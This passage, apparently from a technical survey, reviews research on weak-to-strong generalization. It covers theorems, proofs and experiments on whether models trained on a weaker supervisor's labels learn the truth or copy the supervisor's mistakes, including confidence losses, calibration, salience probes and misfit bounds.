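Here *L* is the description length of the answers under a *prior*, the probabilities that a model assigns before it receives the known answers. *N* is the number of known answers, and *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails. The true answers fit the known ones perfectly, so the procedure's accuracy is at least 1 minus the penalty on the true answers. With 10,000 known answers and *δ* at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 83% if the true answers take 300 bits to describe, but only 45% if they take 3,000 bits, which is useless for yes/no questions.

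The result therefore depends on a prior that gives the truth a short description. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem states that, for very small *δ*, their lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. "Close" means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers from one distribution with a code designed for another. They take a pretrained language model to be the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest sample, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

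Choosing between the two kinds of student depends mainly on this assumption. In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with answers drawn from the generating distribution. If this is the distribution behind the human text that the model learned from, an answer is accurate when it matches what people write, and a widespread misconception counts as correct. If it is the distribution of true answers, the theorem is about truth, but a model trained on human text may approximate that distribution poorly on exactly the questions that people get wrong.

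Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that having the best lower limit does not make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare it with other penalties experimentally. Their explanation of why maximizing coherence works without known answers is a conjecture supported by an informal argument.

Their experiments give some evidence that coherence correlates with truth. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions and convincing but incorrect ones for groups of about five related math problems. A small judge model assigned higher probability to the incorrect solutions when scoring each one alone. But honest solutions in the same group made one another easier to predict more than incorrect ones did. They didn't prompt GPT-5 to base the incorrect solutions on a shared misconception, so the test does not show how the judge would handle a supervisor whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

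In another experiment, the team made a one-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 math problems more coherent over 40 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, usually about halfway through, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. In early trials, the search sometimes settled on answers that were highly coherent but mostly wrong, so the team changed it to stay closer to the model's original answers.

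### Green, grue and the choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Goodman's word "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, so it seems more complicated than "green". In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which means blue if examined before that date and green otherwise, "green" is the more complicated word, because it is defined as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

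Truth and the supervisor's opinion are related in the same way. A language with a basic word for "correct" can define the supervisor's answer as the correct one except on certain kinds of question, and a language with a basic word for "approved by the supervisor" can define the correct answer as the approved one with the same exceptions. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have used successfully in past predictions. This favors "green" over "grue", but it helps less with the supervisor's opinion, which successfully predicts the weak labels.

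The lengths of a thing's shortest descriptions in any two programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to define one language in the other. This number can be arbitrarily large, but in ordinary learning enough data outweighs it, because a wrong rule keeps adding exceptions to the message. More data does not help separate T from R, because each adds 722 bits of exceptions per 1,000 labels. The choice between them therefore depends on the language, however many labels there are.

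### Separating values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the closely related problem of whether an observer can infer what people value from their behavior when they do not always act in their own interest. In the paper's model, a person's behavior results from a *reward function*, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the behavior completely and tries to find the reward function and planner that produced it.

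Without further assumptions, any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behavior. Simplicity should narrow this down, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Behaves as observed, whatever the values | Values nothing |
| Always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | Values doing exactly what the person does |
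| Always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | The reverse of the row above |

The proof compares the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function with that of the behavior alone. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. Each absurd pair consists of the behavior plus a few simple instructions, so its complexity is close to this minimum. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these instructions are short. In a language designed to favor the true pair, the single symbol "0" could stand for it.

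Reversing both parts of the true pair gives another explanation of about the same length. A weak chess player's moves fit someone who wants to win but makes mistakes, and also someone who wants to lose but is just as mistaken about how. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine.

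The same reasoning applies to weak labels with learnable errors. A developer wants to split the labels into correct answers and a pattern of mistakes. Every such split determines the labels, so its description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the labels. The split that treats every label as correct comes within a few bits of that minimum. This holds even if the shortest description of the supervisor states the truth and then the supervisor's mistakes. Simplicity therefore never gives much reason to think that a supervisor with learnable errors makes any mistakes.

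The developer has more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only behavior. Facts about a program also affect whether it crashes, and a student may have learned about crashes in pretraining. The truth then helps to explain crashes as well as labels, which may justify the length needed to describe it. This applies only to facts with such visible effects, and the student still has to connect those facts with the question the supervisor is answering.

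Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge one another's values and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation, and they suggest giving such assumptions to machines. For the engineer who labels programs, one such assumption might be that engineers overlook bugs more often than they see bugs that aren't there. This would count against a student like R, which rejects many programs that the engineer was right to approve, but the labels alone cannot show that the assumption is true.

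## Confidence and prominence as signs of truth

A capable student may have learned the truth in pretraining and still favor it over a wrong weak label. If so, its most confident answers should usually be true, and truth should be among the features its activations represent most prominently. A developer can measure both confidence and prominence (also called *salience*) without ground truth.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

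Ordinary finetuning penalizes a student for every departure from the weak labels, including those that correct a mistake. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues added a term that strengthens the student's own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

For a yes/no question *x*, *f*(*x*) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and *f_w*(*x*) is the supervisor's probability. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target beside it. The target *f̂_t*(*x*) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. One term therefore pulls the student toward the supervisor's probability, the other pulls it toward certainty in the answer it already favors, and *α* sets their relative weight.

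Together, the two terms act like a single target, (1 − *α*)*f_w* + *αf̂_t*. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 30% chance of working and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary finetuning would pull the student down to 30%. With *α* at 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

so the student keeps its answer. When *α* is above one half, the target is on the student's side however sure the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues started *α* at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so at the very beginning only the weak labels steer the student.

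A student could satisfy the confidence term by answering "yes" to everything with complete certainty. To prevent this, the team set the threshold so that exactly half of each training batch counted as "yes". This assumes that about half of the correct answers are "yes", which was true here because the team had balanced the datasets. Simpler confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

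The auxiliary confidence loss was the team's best method on the language benchmarks in 2023. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases they matched the ground truth more often than the weak labels they had learned from. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, choosing the checkpoint with ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with ordinary finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. When the two were close in size, the loss helped little or made the student slightly worse.

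Later experiments with smaller models found more modest effects. EleutherAI tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on 21 datasets, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the loss raised PGR from 0.22 to 0.30 on a reading-comprehension dataset. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for GPT-2 models judging whether replies are harmless. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), students tended to do worse on tests of trustworthiness as *α* rose from 0 to 1. These results are compatible with the original one, which depended on a very large gap between student and supervisor. Researchers still use the loss as a baseline for new methods, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

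Goel and colleagues also trained their students with this loss. The students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors were less similar.

### Sure of the answer or sure of the label

A student trained on weak labels may give a program a 95% probability of "works". This could be its estimate of the chance that the program works, or of the chance that the engineer will label it that way. The confidence loss strengthens the answer in both cases.

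The two probabilities can be far apart. The table compares them for the engineer who presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the engineer who overlooks nine in ten bugs of one kind, and an engineer who approves almost any program that looks tidy.

| Program | Probability that it works | Probability that the engineer labels it "works" |
|---|---|---|
| Works; the engineer sometimes presses the wrong button | 100% | 80% |
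| Has a bug that the engineer usually overlooks | 0% | 90% |
| Looks tidy, but is too complicated for the student to judge | 60% | 99% |

With random slips, a student that predicts labels can never be more than 80% sure, while a truth-tracking student can be certain, so choosing the more confident student gives the right result. With the overlooked bug, both students are confident but give opposite answers. With the tidy program, the imitator is far more confident, because the engineer's reaction is easier to predict than the program's behavior. A developer who selects for confidence would then reject the truth-tracking student, even though it has good reason to be unsure.

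Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, followed by "What do you think?", so that the student could predict every weak label by reading it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The loss still helped on several tasks, but it strengthens whatever answer the student leans toward early in training, and here that was usually the supervisor's. Future models may be able to predict human opinions almost as easily, even though real supervisors will not write their answers in the prompt.

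### When confidence measures accuracy

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. A calibrated student's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a developer could work out its accuracy without an answer key.

Single neural networks are usually overconfident, but groups of separately trained networks, called *ensembles*, tend to be better calibrated. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) used this to explain why two copies of a network, trained on the same labeled images with different random seeds, disagreed on new images about as often as each was wrong. Their rate of disagreement could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

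| Difference between the two runs | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |

These figures are for networks trained on 10,000 examples to sort small photographs into ten categories. Disagreement also tracked small changes in error when the team varied settings such as the network's width.

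Jiang and colleagues prove that if the ensemble is calibrated, the average disagreement between training runs equals their average error. For yes/no questions, the proof takes a few lines and starts with all the questions to which a given share *q* of the training runs would answer "yes".

1. Two runs disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no". The probability of this is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, or 2*q*(1 − *q*).
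2. If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is correct for a share *q* of these questions. A run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − *q*.
3. "No" is correct for the remaining 1 − *q*, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability *q*.
4. The error rate is therefore *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

For example, if 90% of the runs answer "yes", both rates are 18%. The rates are equal for every value of *q*, so they are equal across all the questions. In effect, calibration means the correct answers are distributed like the answers of one more training run.

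If the ensemble is not quite calibrated, the difference between disagreement and error cannot exceed a measure of its calibration error. In the experiments above, this limit was three to four times the actual difference.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because a developer needs the correct answers to new questions to check that an ensemble is calibrated on them, and could use those answers to measure the error rate directly. They also show that the theorem holds for any model that outputs probabilities, because the expected disagreement is the error rate that those probabilities predict. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that a model predicts its own error rate correctly if its probabilities are correct.

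The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from questions with known answers. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 image classifiers. Calibration was worse on images where the classifiers disagreed more, which is where an estimate of their error matters most. It was also worse overall on images from a partly different source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration did not explain this relationship.

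Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels, though they suggest that developers may be able to assume calibration when new data resembles the training data. With other data, their results were mixed. When pretrained networks learned from one style of image, such as photographs or cartoons, and were tested on another, they often disagreed with each other at about the same rate as they erred. But the two rates did not match for some pairs of styles, including photographs and sketches.

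Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on one kind of data seldom stay calibrated on another. Their method estimates accuracy from the share of answers above a confidence threshold. The probabilities need not be correct, but the method still assumes that this share matches accuracy on the new data.

The networks in these experiments learned from correct labels. Weak labels make the problem harder, because students trained on a supervisor's answers may be calibrated to what the supervisor would say rather than to what is true. Comparing runs doesn't fully solve this. Two runs that produce the same student, whether S or T, never disagree, so disagreement reveals mistakes that vary by chance between runs but not a learnable error that every run picks up.

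A developer might use the supervisor's confidence instead, and train only on the labels it is surest of. Burns and colleagues tried this with the most confident 5% to 20% of labels. Their supervisors had learned from ground truth and were typically well calibrated, but the filter helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The filter would also keep errors the supervisor is confident about, such as an engineer's label on code with a bug they confidently overlooked.

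### What a model represents most prominently

A feature is prominent if a model's activations vary strongly along it. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) call such features salient and show that contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for confident and consistent answers, also tends to find them.

Let *X* and *Y* be the values of a feature for the "Yes" and "No" statements of a contrast pair, after subtracting the average of each group. The variance of their difference, which measures how salient the feature is, equals

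$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

where *E* stands for the average. The squared terms are large if the feature takes extreme values, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance if *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Suppose a feature is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Its variance is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A feature that is always the same for both statements of a pair has a variance of 0, so a probe should ignore it.

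Yet CCS probes have learned to detect a random word such as "Banana", although it appears in both statements of a pair. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as whether a prompt either contains "Banana" or ends in "positive", but not both. This combination differs between the two statements, in a direction that depends on whether the prompt contains "Banana". Subtracting the average over the whole dataset does not remove the difference, because opposite differences cancel out in the average.

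*Cluster normalization* tries to remove such combinations before training the probe:

1. Average the activations of the two statements in each pair. This cancels whatever has opposite values in the two statements, including truth.
2. Sort these averages into clusters. Prompts with "Banana" should end up in a different cluster from prompts with another word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" and "No" activations of each cluster, instead of those of the whole dataset, and rescale the result.

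Within a cluster, the unwanted difference always has the same direction, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Laurito and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using both CCS and PCA probes.

| Distraction in the prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
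| A character's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |

Cluster normalization does not separate what a model knows from what a character in the prompt would say, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. In another test, they asked whether claims were true, and some prompts introduced the answers as a careful professor's. The introduction raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, and the figures with cluster normalization were almost the same. Cluster normalization would probably fail to remove a supervisor's opinion too. The supervisor accepts one statement of a pair and rejects the other, so averaging the pair cancels the opinion just as it cancels truth. The opinion therefore doesn't affect the clusters, and the later steps don't remove it.

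Training can also change what a model represents prominently. Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the text of chat conversations, without using data on which replies people preferred, and then trained them on weak labels for those preferences. Adding the first step raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 points.

They also found that finetuning on weak labels can make the truth more prominent. A simple probe trained on ground truth reached an average accuracy of 72% on the original model's activations. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on ground truth. The finetuned model represented the correct answers more clearly, even though some of the labels were wrong. But the probe needed correct labels to find those answers, and the experiment did not measure whether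 the supervisor's opinion also became more prominent.

### Tests with competing features

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods that use little or no ground truth still find it when another feature is more prominent. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Each method gave every statement a score for how likely it was to be true:

- Prompting methods compared the probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. One version gave no examples, and another gave examples that the model had labeled itself over several rounds.
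- CCS and PCA probes used the model's activations without labels, except that the researchers used true labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true".
- An *easy-to-hard* probe learned from correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Mixed methods trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, or combined the scores of up to 256 probes.

In one task, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

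| Feature of the randomly chosen solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with its answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suspect that the opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. If so, choosing between students is harder, because an imitator follows someone's opinion. Cluster normalization did not noticeably improve the CCS or PCA probes on this task.

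The methods also tended to find the same feature whatever the prompt asked for. On the PolitiFact statements, every method except combinations of PCA probes found political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. All the methods did well when it asked about political leaning. In a similar test, the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. For every method except prompting with self-labeled examples, the scores matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

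Another set of tests used unbalanced training data, which is realistic because most of the programs an overseer checks will be harmless. The model had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malicious software. Canavan and colleagues measured the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 50% for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 75%. That probe never used the unbalanced data, and it reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

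On the math problems, CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well or better when all of them were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising, because subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false in both cases.

The last test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the political claims. To measure this, the team calculated how much of the variance in an equal mixture of the scores came from the math solutions:

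$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\text{math scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{all scores})}$$

The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political scores all lie near the average math score. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some ranked the math solutions well. High confidence therefore did not show that a question had a correct answer. But the mixture was artificial, and some methods simply gave different scores to the two kinds of text.

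Canavan and colleagues hoped to solve these problems by combining many probes or by adding easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

The study did not test finetuning or any weak-to-strong method, so it is only indirect evidence about the confidence loss. Weak labels might help where these methods failed. If a supervisor's labels match factual accuracy more closely than they match political leaning, training on them should favor accuracy, even if political leaning is more prominent at first. But the supervisor's own opinion would still fit the labels best.

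## Errors the student cannot learn

Imitating the supervisor fits the weak labels best, but a student can do this only if it can represent the supervisor's mistakes. A student that can represent the truth but not the mistakes cannot learn them, however long it trains, so its answers stay some distance from the weak labels. This distance is called the *misfit*, and a developer can calculate it without ground truth. Under the right conditions, it measures how much the student has improved on its supervisor.

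### Misfit and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for questions with numerical answers. Let *f* be the correct answer, *g* the weak label and *s* the student's answer, and let *E* stand for the average over all questions. Their theorem states that

$$E(s-f)^2 \le E(g-f)^2 - E(s-g)^2$$

The last term is the misfit, so the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount. The supervisor's answers can be anything, but the theorem makes three assumptions about the student:

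- The functions it can learn form a *convex* class, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the class. This is true if finetuning changes only a network's last linear layer, but usually not if it changes the whole network.
- The class contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the class that is closest to the weak labels.

The proof compares the student with a slightly more truthful version of itself.

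1. Write *g* − *f* as (*g* − *s*) + (*s* − *f*). Squaring and averaging gives
$$E(g-f)^2 = E(g-s)^2 + E(s-f)^2 + 2E[(g-s)(s-f)]$$
2. Move the student a small fraction *t* of the way toward the truth, to *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*). This function is also in the class, because the class is convex and contains both *s* and *f*.
3. The squared distance of the new function from the weak labels is
$$E(g-s)^2 + 2t\,E[(g-s)(s-f)] + t^2E(s-f)^2$$
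4. This cannot be less than *E*(*g* − *s*)², because *s* is the closest function in the class. When *t* is tiny, the *t*² term is negligible, so *E*[(*g* − *s*)(*s* − *f*)] cannot be negative.
5. Dropping this term from the equation in step 1 leaves *E*(*g* − *f*)² ≥ *E*(*g* − *s*)² + *E*(*s* − *f*)², which is the theorem.

### An example in the plane

In an example with two numerical questions, each pair of answers is a point in the plane. The supervisor answers (2, 2). The student can give any answer to the first question but always answers 0 to the second, so its points all lie on the horizontal axis. The closest of these to the supervisor's point is (2, 0), and the squared misfit is 4.

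| Correct answers | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 9 | −8 | 4 |

In the first row, the truth is on the axis, and the student improves on the supervisor by exactly the misfit. In the second row, the truth is outside the student's class. The supervisor's answer to the second question is nearly right, but the student discards it. The developer sees the same weak labels, student and misfit in both rows.

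If the correct answers are (*a*, *b*), the gain is

$$(2-b)^2 - b^2 = 4 - 4b$$

so the student improves on its supervisor only if *b* is less than 1. Li and Cai, whose two worlds with identical observations also depend on a feature the student cannot represent, prove the general form of this equation. For a student like this one, the gain is the misfit minus twice the overlap between the truth and the part of the labels that the student did not absorb. The overlap is the average product of the two, or here their summed product, 2*b*. Calculating it requires information about the truth.

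Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for a truth slightly outside the class. If the truth's squared distance from the class is *ε*, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √*ε*. In the plane, a truth at a height of 0.1 has an *ε* of only 0.01, but the gain falls from 4 to 3.6.

### Choosing students by their misfit

A developer cannot always find the most accurate student by choosing the one with the largest misfit, because students with equal misfit can have different errors. Suppose another student can only give answers on the vertical axis. Trained on the same labels, it answers (0, 2), and its squared misfit is also 4. If the truth is (1, 0), the horizontal student has an error of 1 and the vertical student an error of 5. If the truth is (0, 1), these errors are reversed. Students T and R also have equal misfit, since each disagrees with the supervisor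 on 200 yes/no questions.

A large misfit can also result from poor training. A student at (−3, 0) has a squared misfit of 29 and, if the truth is (1, 0), an error of 16. The theorem does not apply to this student, because it could have fitted the labels better. The misfit therefore cannot be used to choose which checkpoint to keep.

Comparing students with different supervisors is no easier. A supervisor that answers (4, 5) produces a student at (4, 0), with a squared misfit of 25. If the truth is (1, 0), this student's error is 25 lower than its supervisor's but is still 9, compared with 1 for the better supervisor's student. Charikar and colleagues therefore rank students by the supervisor's true error minus the misfit. Among eight students that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the top-ranked one had the lowest true error, but calculating the supervisor's true error requires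 ground truth.

If the theorem's assumptions had held exactly, no student's error could have exceeded its score in this ranking. All eight students' errors did, by 0.04 to 0.17 on scores of about 0.9 to 1.2. Even so, gain and misfit were close in most of the experiments, which used synthetic data and three sets of molecular measurements.

In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so the one with the better internal representation taught the other. The misfit now matched the *loss* in accuracy. Size did not reliably indicate which model was better. When data for learning representations was scarce, a two-layer network learned better ones than an eight-layer network.

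### Relaxing the assumptions

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to classification, measuring both error and misfit with cross-entropy and the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. The class must still be convex and contain the truth. The student must also minimize its divergence from the supervisor in the reverse of the direction used in standard training, which gives a different result because the divergence is not symmetric. An ordinary classification layer does not form a convex class, so they train a weighted average of many such layers. With 100 layers, the gain closely matched the misfit.

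*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an inequality that doesn't require the class to be convex or to contain the truth. Instead of these assumptions, it has an extra error term, which disappears if the student gives the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. The guarantee is then about the average over those supervisors.

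In the plane, suppose chance events in the supervisor's training lead it to answer (2, 2) or (2, −2) with equal probability. The student answers (2, 0) in both cases, which is the average of the two. If the truth is (2, 3), the supervisors' squared errors are 1 and 25, an average of 13, and the student's is 9. The student gains 4 on average, which equals the misfit, even though the truth is outside its class. But if a developer's supervisor happened to answer (2, 2), the student is still worse than that supervisor. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that every possible supervisor makes.

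### Mistakes that cost the student elsewhere

A student may be able to reproduce a mistake only by getting other questions wrong too. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, base their theory on this possibility. They give each input a set of *neighbors*, such as paraphrases of a text, and assume that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer.

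In their experiment, the supervisor is a crude rule for movie reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule mislabels a negative review that calls the film an incredible waste of time, but correctly labels paraphrases that use "horrible" instead. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also misjudging reviews that the rule labeled correctly.

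This works when a condition called *expansion* holds. Among inputs with the same true answer, if a set makes up a large enough fraction *u* of those the supervisor labeled correctly, its neighbors must include more than a fraction *c* × *u* of those the supervisor labeled incorrectly. Here *c* measures the strength of the expansion. The condition only has to hold for sets that the student could produce by being right about some inputs and wrong about others.

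Suppose *c* is 0.8, and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labeled negative reviews and gives the same answer to every paraphrase of the ones it gets right. These paraphrases include more than 72% (0.8 × 90%) of the negative reviews the supervisor mislabeled, so the student corrects at least that share of those mistakes.

Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a pretrained model's representations of the reviews. The table shows the classifier's highest error in five training runs and their theory's limit on that error.

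| True answer | Measured expansion | Supervisor's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly predicted that the student would do better than its supervisor on negative reviews. It did not guarantee this for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse.

Lang and colleagues prove that expansion fails if even one student in the class can reproduce every weak label. A classifier that only counts words can do this by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". Expansion is also weak when the supervisor mislabels an example and all its neighbors. For example, if an engineer overlooks a bug however the program is written, rewriting the program does not produce a correctly labeled neighbor. The student can then learn the mistake without becoming less accurate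 on other examples, and checking that it gives neighbors the same answer will not expose the mistake.

### Checking expansion requires true labels

Lang and colleagues show that expansion can be checked from a finite sample, but the check is not label-free. It requires:

- samples of inputs that the supervisor labeled correctly and of inputs that it labeled incorrectly, together with their true labels;
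- a way to find, for an input in one group, a neighbor in the other;
- a search for the set with the weakest expansion among all those the student could produce.

Sorting the inputs into the two groups and identifying the student's mistakes both require the true labels. So does finding neighbors for mislabeled reviews, because the team had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence to include the word that would lead to the right label. An exact search would take too long, so they retrained the student on many samples and used the lowest expansion they found. This may miss the set with the weakest expansion, which would overestimate expansion.

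A developer with these labels could grade the students directly. Lang and colleagues use the check as evidence that expansion occurs in real data, not as a way to select models. A developer would have to assume that expansion also occurs on a task without known answers.

### Whether stronger students imitate more

A stronger student can express more, which makes one of these conditions easier to meet and another harder. Its class is more likely to contain the truth, but also the supervisor's mistakes. If the student in the plane could reach every point, it could express (2, 3), but training would take it to (2, 2), where the misfit is zero and the student is a copy of the supervisor.

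In the first large experiments, in 2023, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisors had got wrong. This surprised them, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels. They suggested that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to learn from limited data.

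The same team then varied how hard the supervisor was to imitate. They recorded a language model's activations on science questions, then gave the supervisor only some of the features in those activations and the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly.

| Errors in the weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Mistakes of a supervisor with fewer features | Little better than its supervisor |
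| Random errors, equally frequent | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Both kinds together | About as accurate as the supervisor before the random errors |

In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's mistakes. In a related experiment on language tasks, Burns and colleagues changed the correct labels of the longest questions to wrong ones. Students learned this simple pattern much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes, although both sets of labels were equally accurate. These results suggest that larger students copied less in the original experiments because the supervisor's mistakes were hard for them to learn, but human mistakes may not be.

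Later studies disagree on whether students learn their supervisors' errors. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini learned their supervisors' mistakes from ordinary finetuning. In one test, a weaker model answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual errors. GPT-3.5 could normally list rhymes for "instruct", but after training on these answers, it only said, in pirate style, that it would list them. In their mathematical model, a student trained only on a biased supervisor's labels has an expected error at least as large as the supervisor's squared bias.

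Somerstep and colleagues avoided this by putting some of the weak answers in the original model's prompt and having it answer the training questions again. They then trained the student on the new answers, which kept the style but corrected factual errors. The method relies on the original model having the right knowledge and taking only the style from the examples. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that training a strong model directly on a weaker one's outputs reduces the strong model's general ability. It instead proposes training on the difference between two weak models, one of which is better at the task.

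*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains with larger students and with supervisors closer to the student in size, though only for its own training method. A stronger student can also become more accurate while recovering less of the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling. In an image-classification test by Burns and colleagues, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy taught two students. The student with the higher ceiling reached 64.2% accuracy with a PGR of 42%, while the other reached 60.7% with a PGR of 58%.

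Mathematical studies help explain why the results differ. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a student inherits the supervisor's full error along the directions it learns and suppresses it along the others. Zeinalpour and Najafi model a student that has more features than its supervisor. When there are fewer weak labels than student features, the student improves on its supervisor only within a certain range of label counts, and too many labels destroy the gain. When there are fewer features than labels, the student needs a minimum number of features to improve, and more labels help.

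Xu and colleagues found that a larger student can make some improvement more certain without increasing the improvement. In their regression example, the gain approaches a floor as the student grows. This floor is three quarters of the variance between supervisors when there are a quarter as many weak labels as input features.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in simple two-layer networks, under favorable conditions, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's, so making the supervisor's error ten times smaller makes the student's a hundred times smaller. With other stopping times or target functions, the student may not improve on the supervisor at all.

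*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies features that predict the right answer only in some groups of data. In its model, the student's gain over its supervisor is larger when the two are less similar. The gain shrinks as the proportions of the groups in the student's data move away from those in the supervisor's.

Whether a student imitates its supervisor therefore depends both on its strength and on whether it can learn the supervisor's mistakes from the labels and training time available. Future models will probably be better at predicting people, so the early trend is weak evidence that they will copy human mistakes less.

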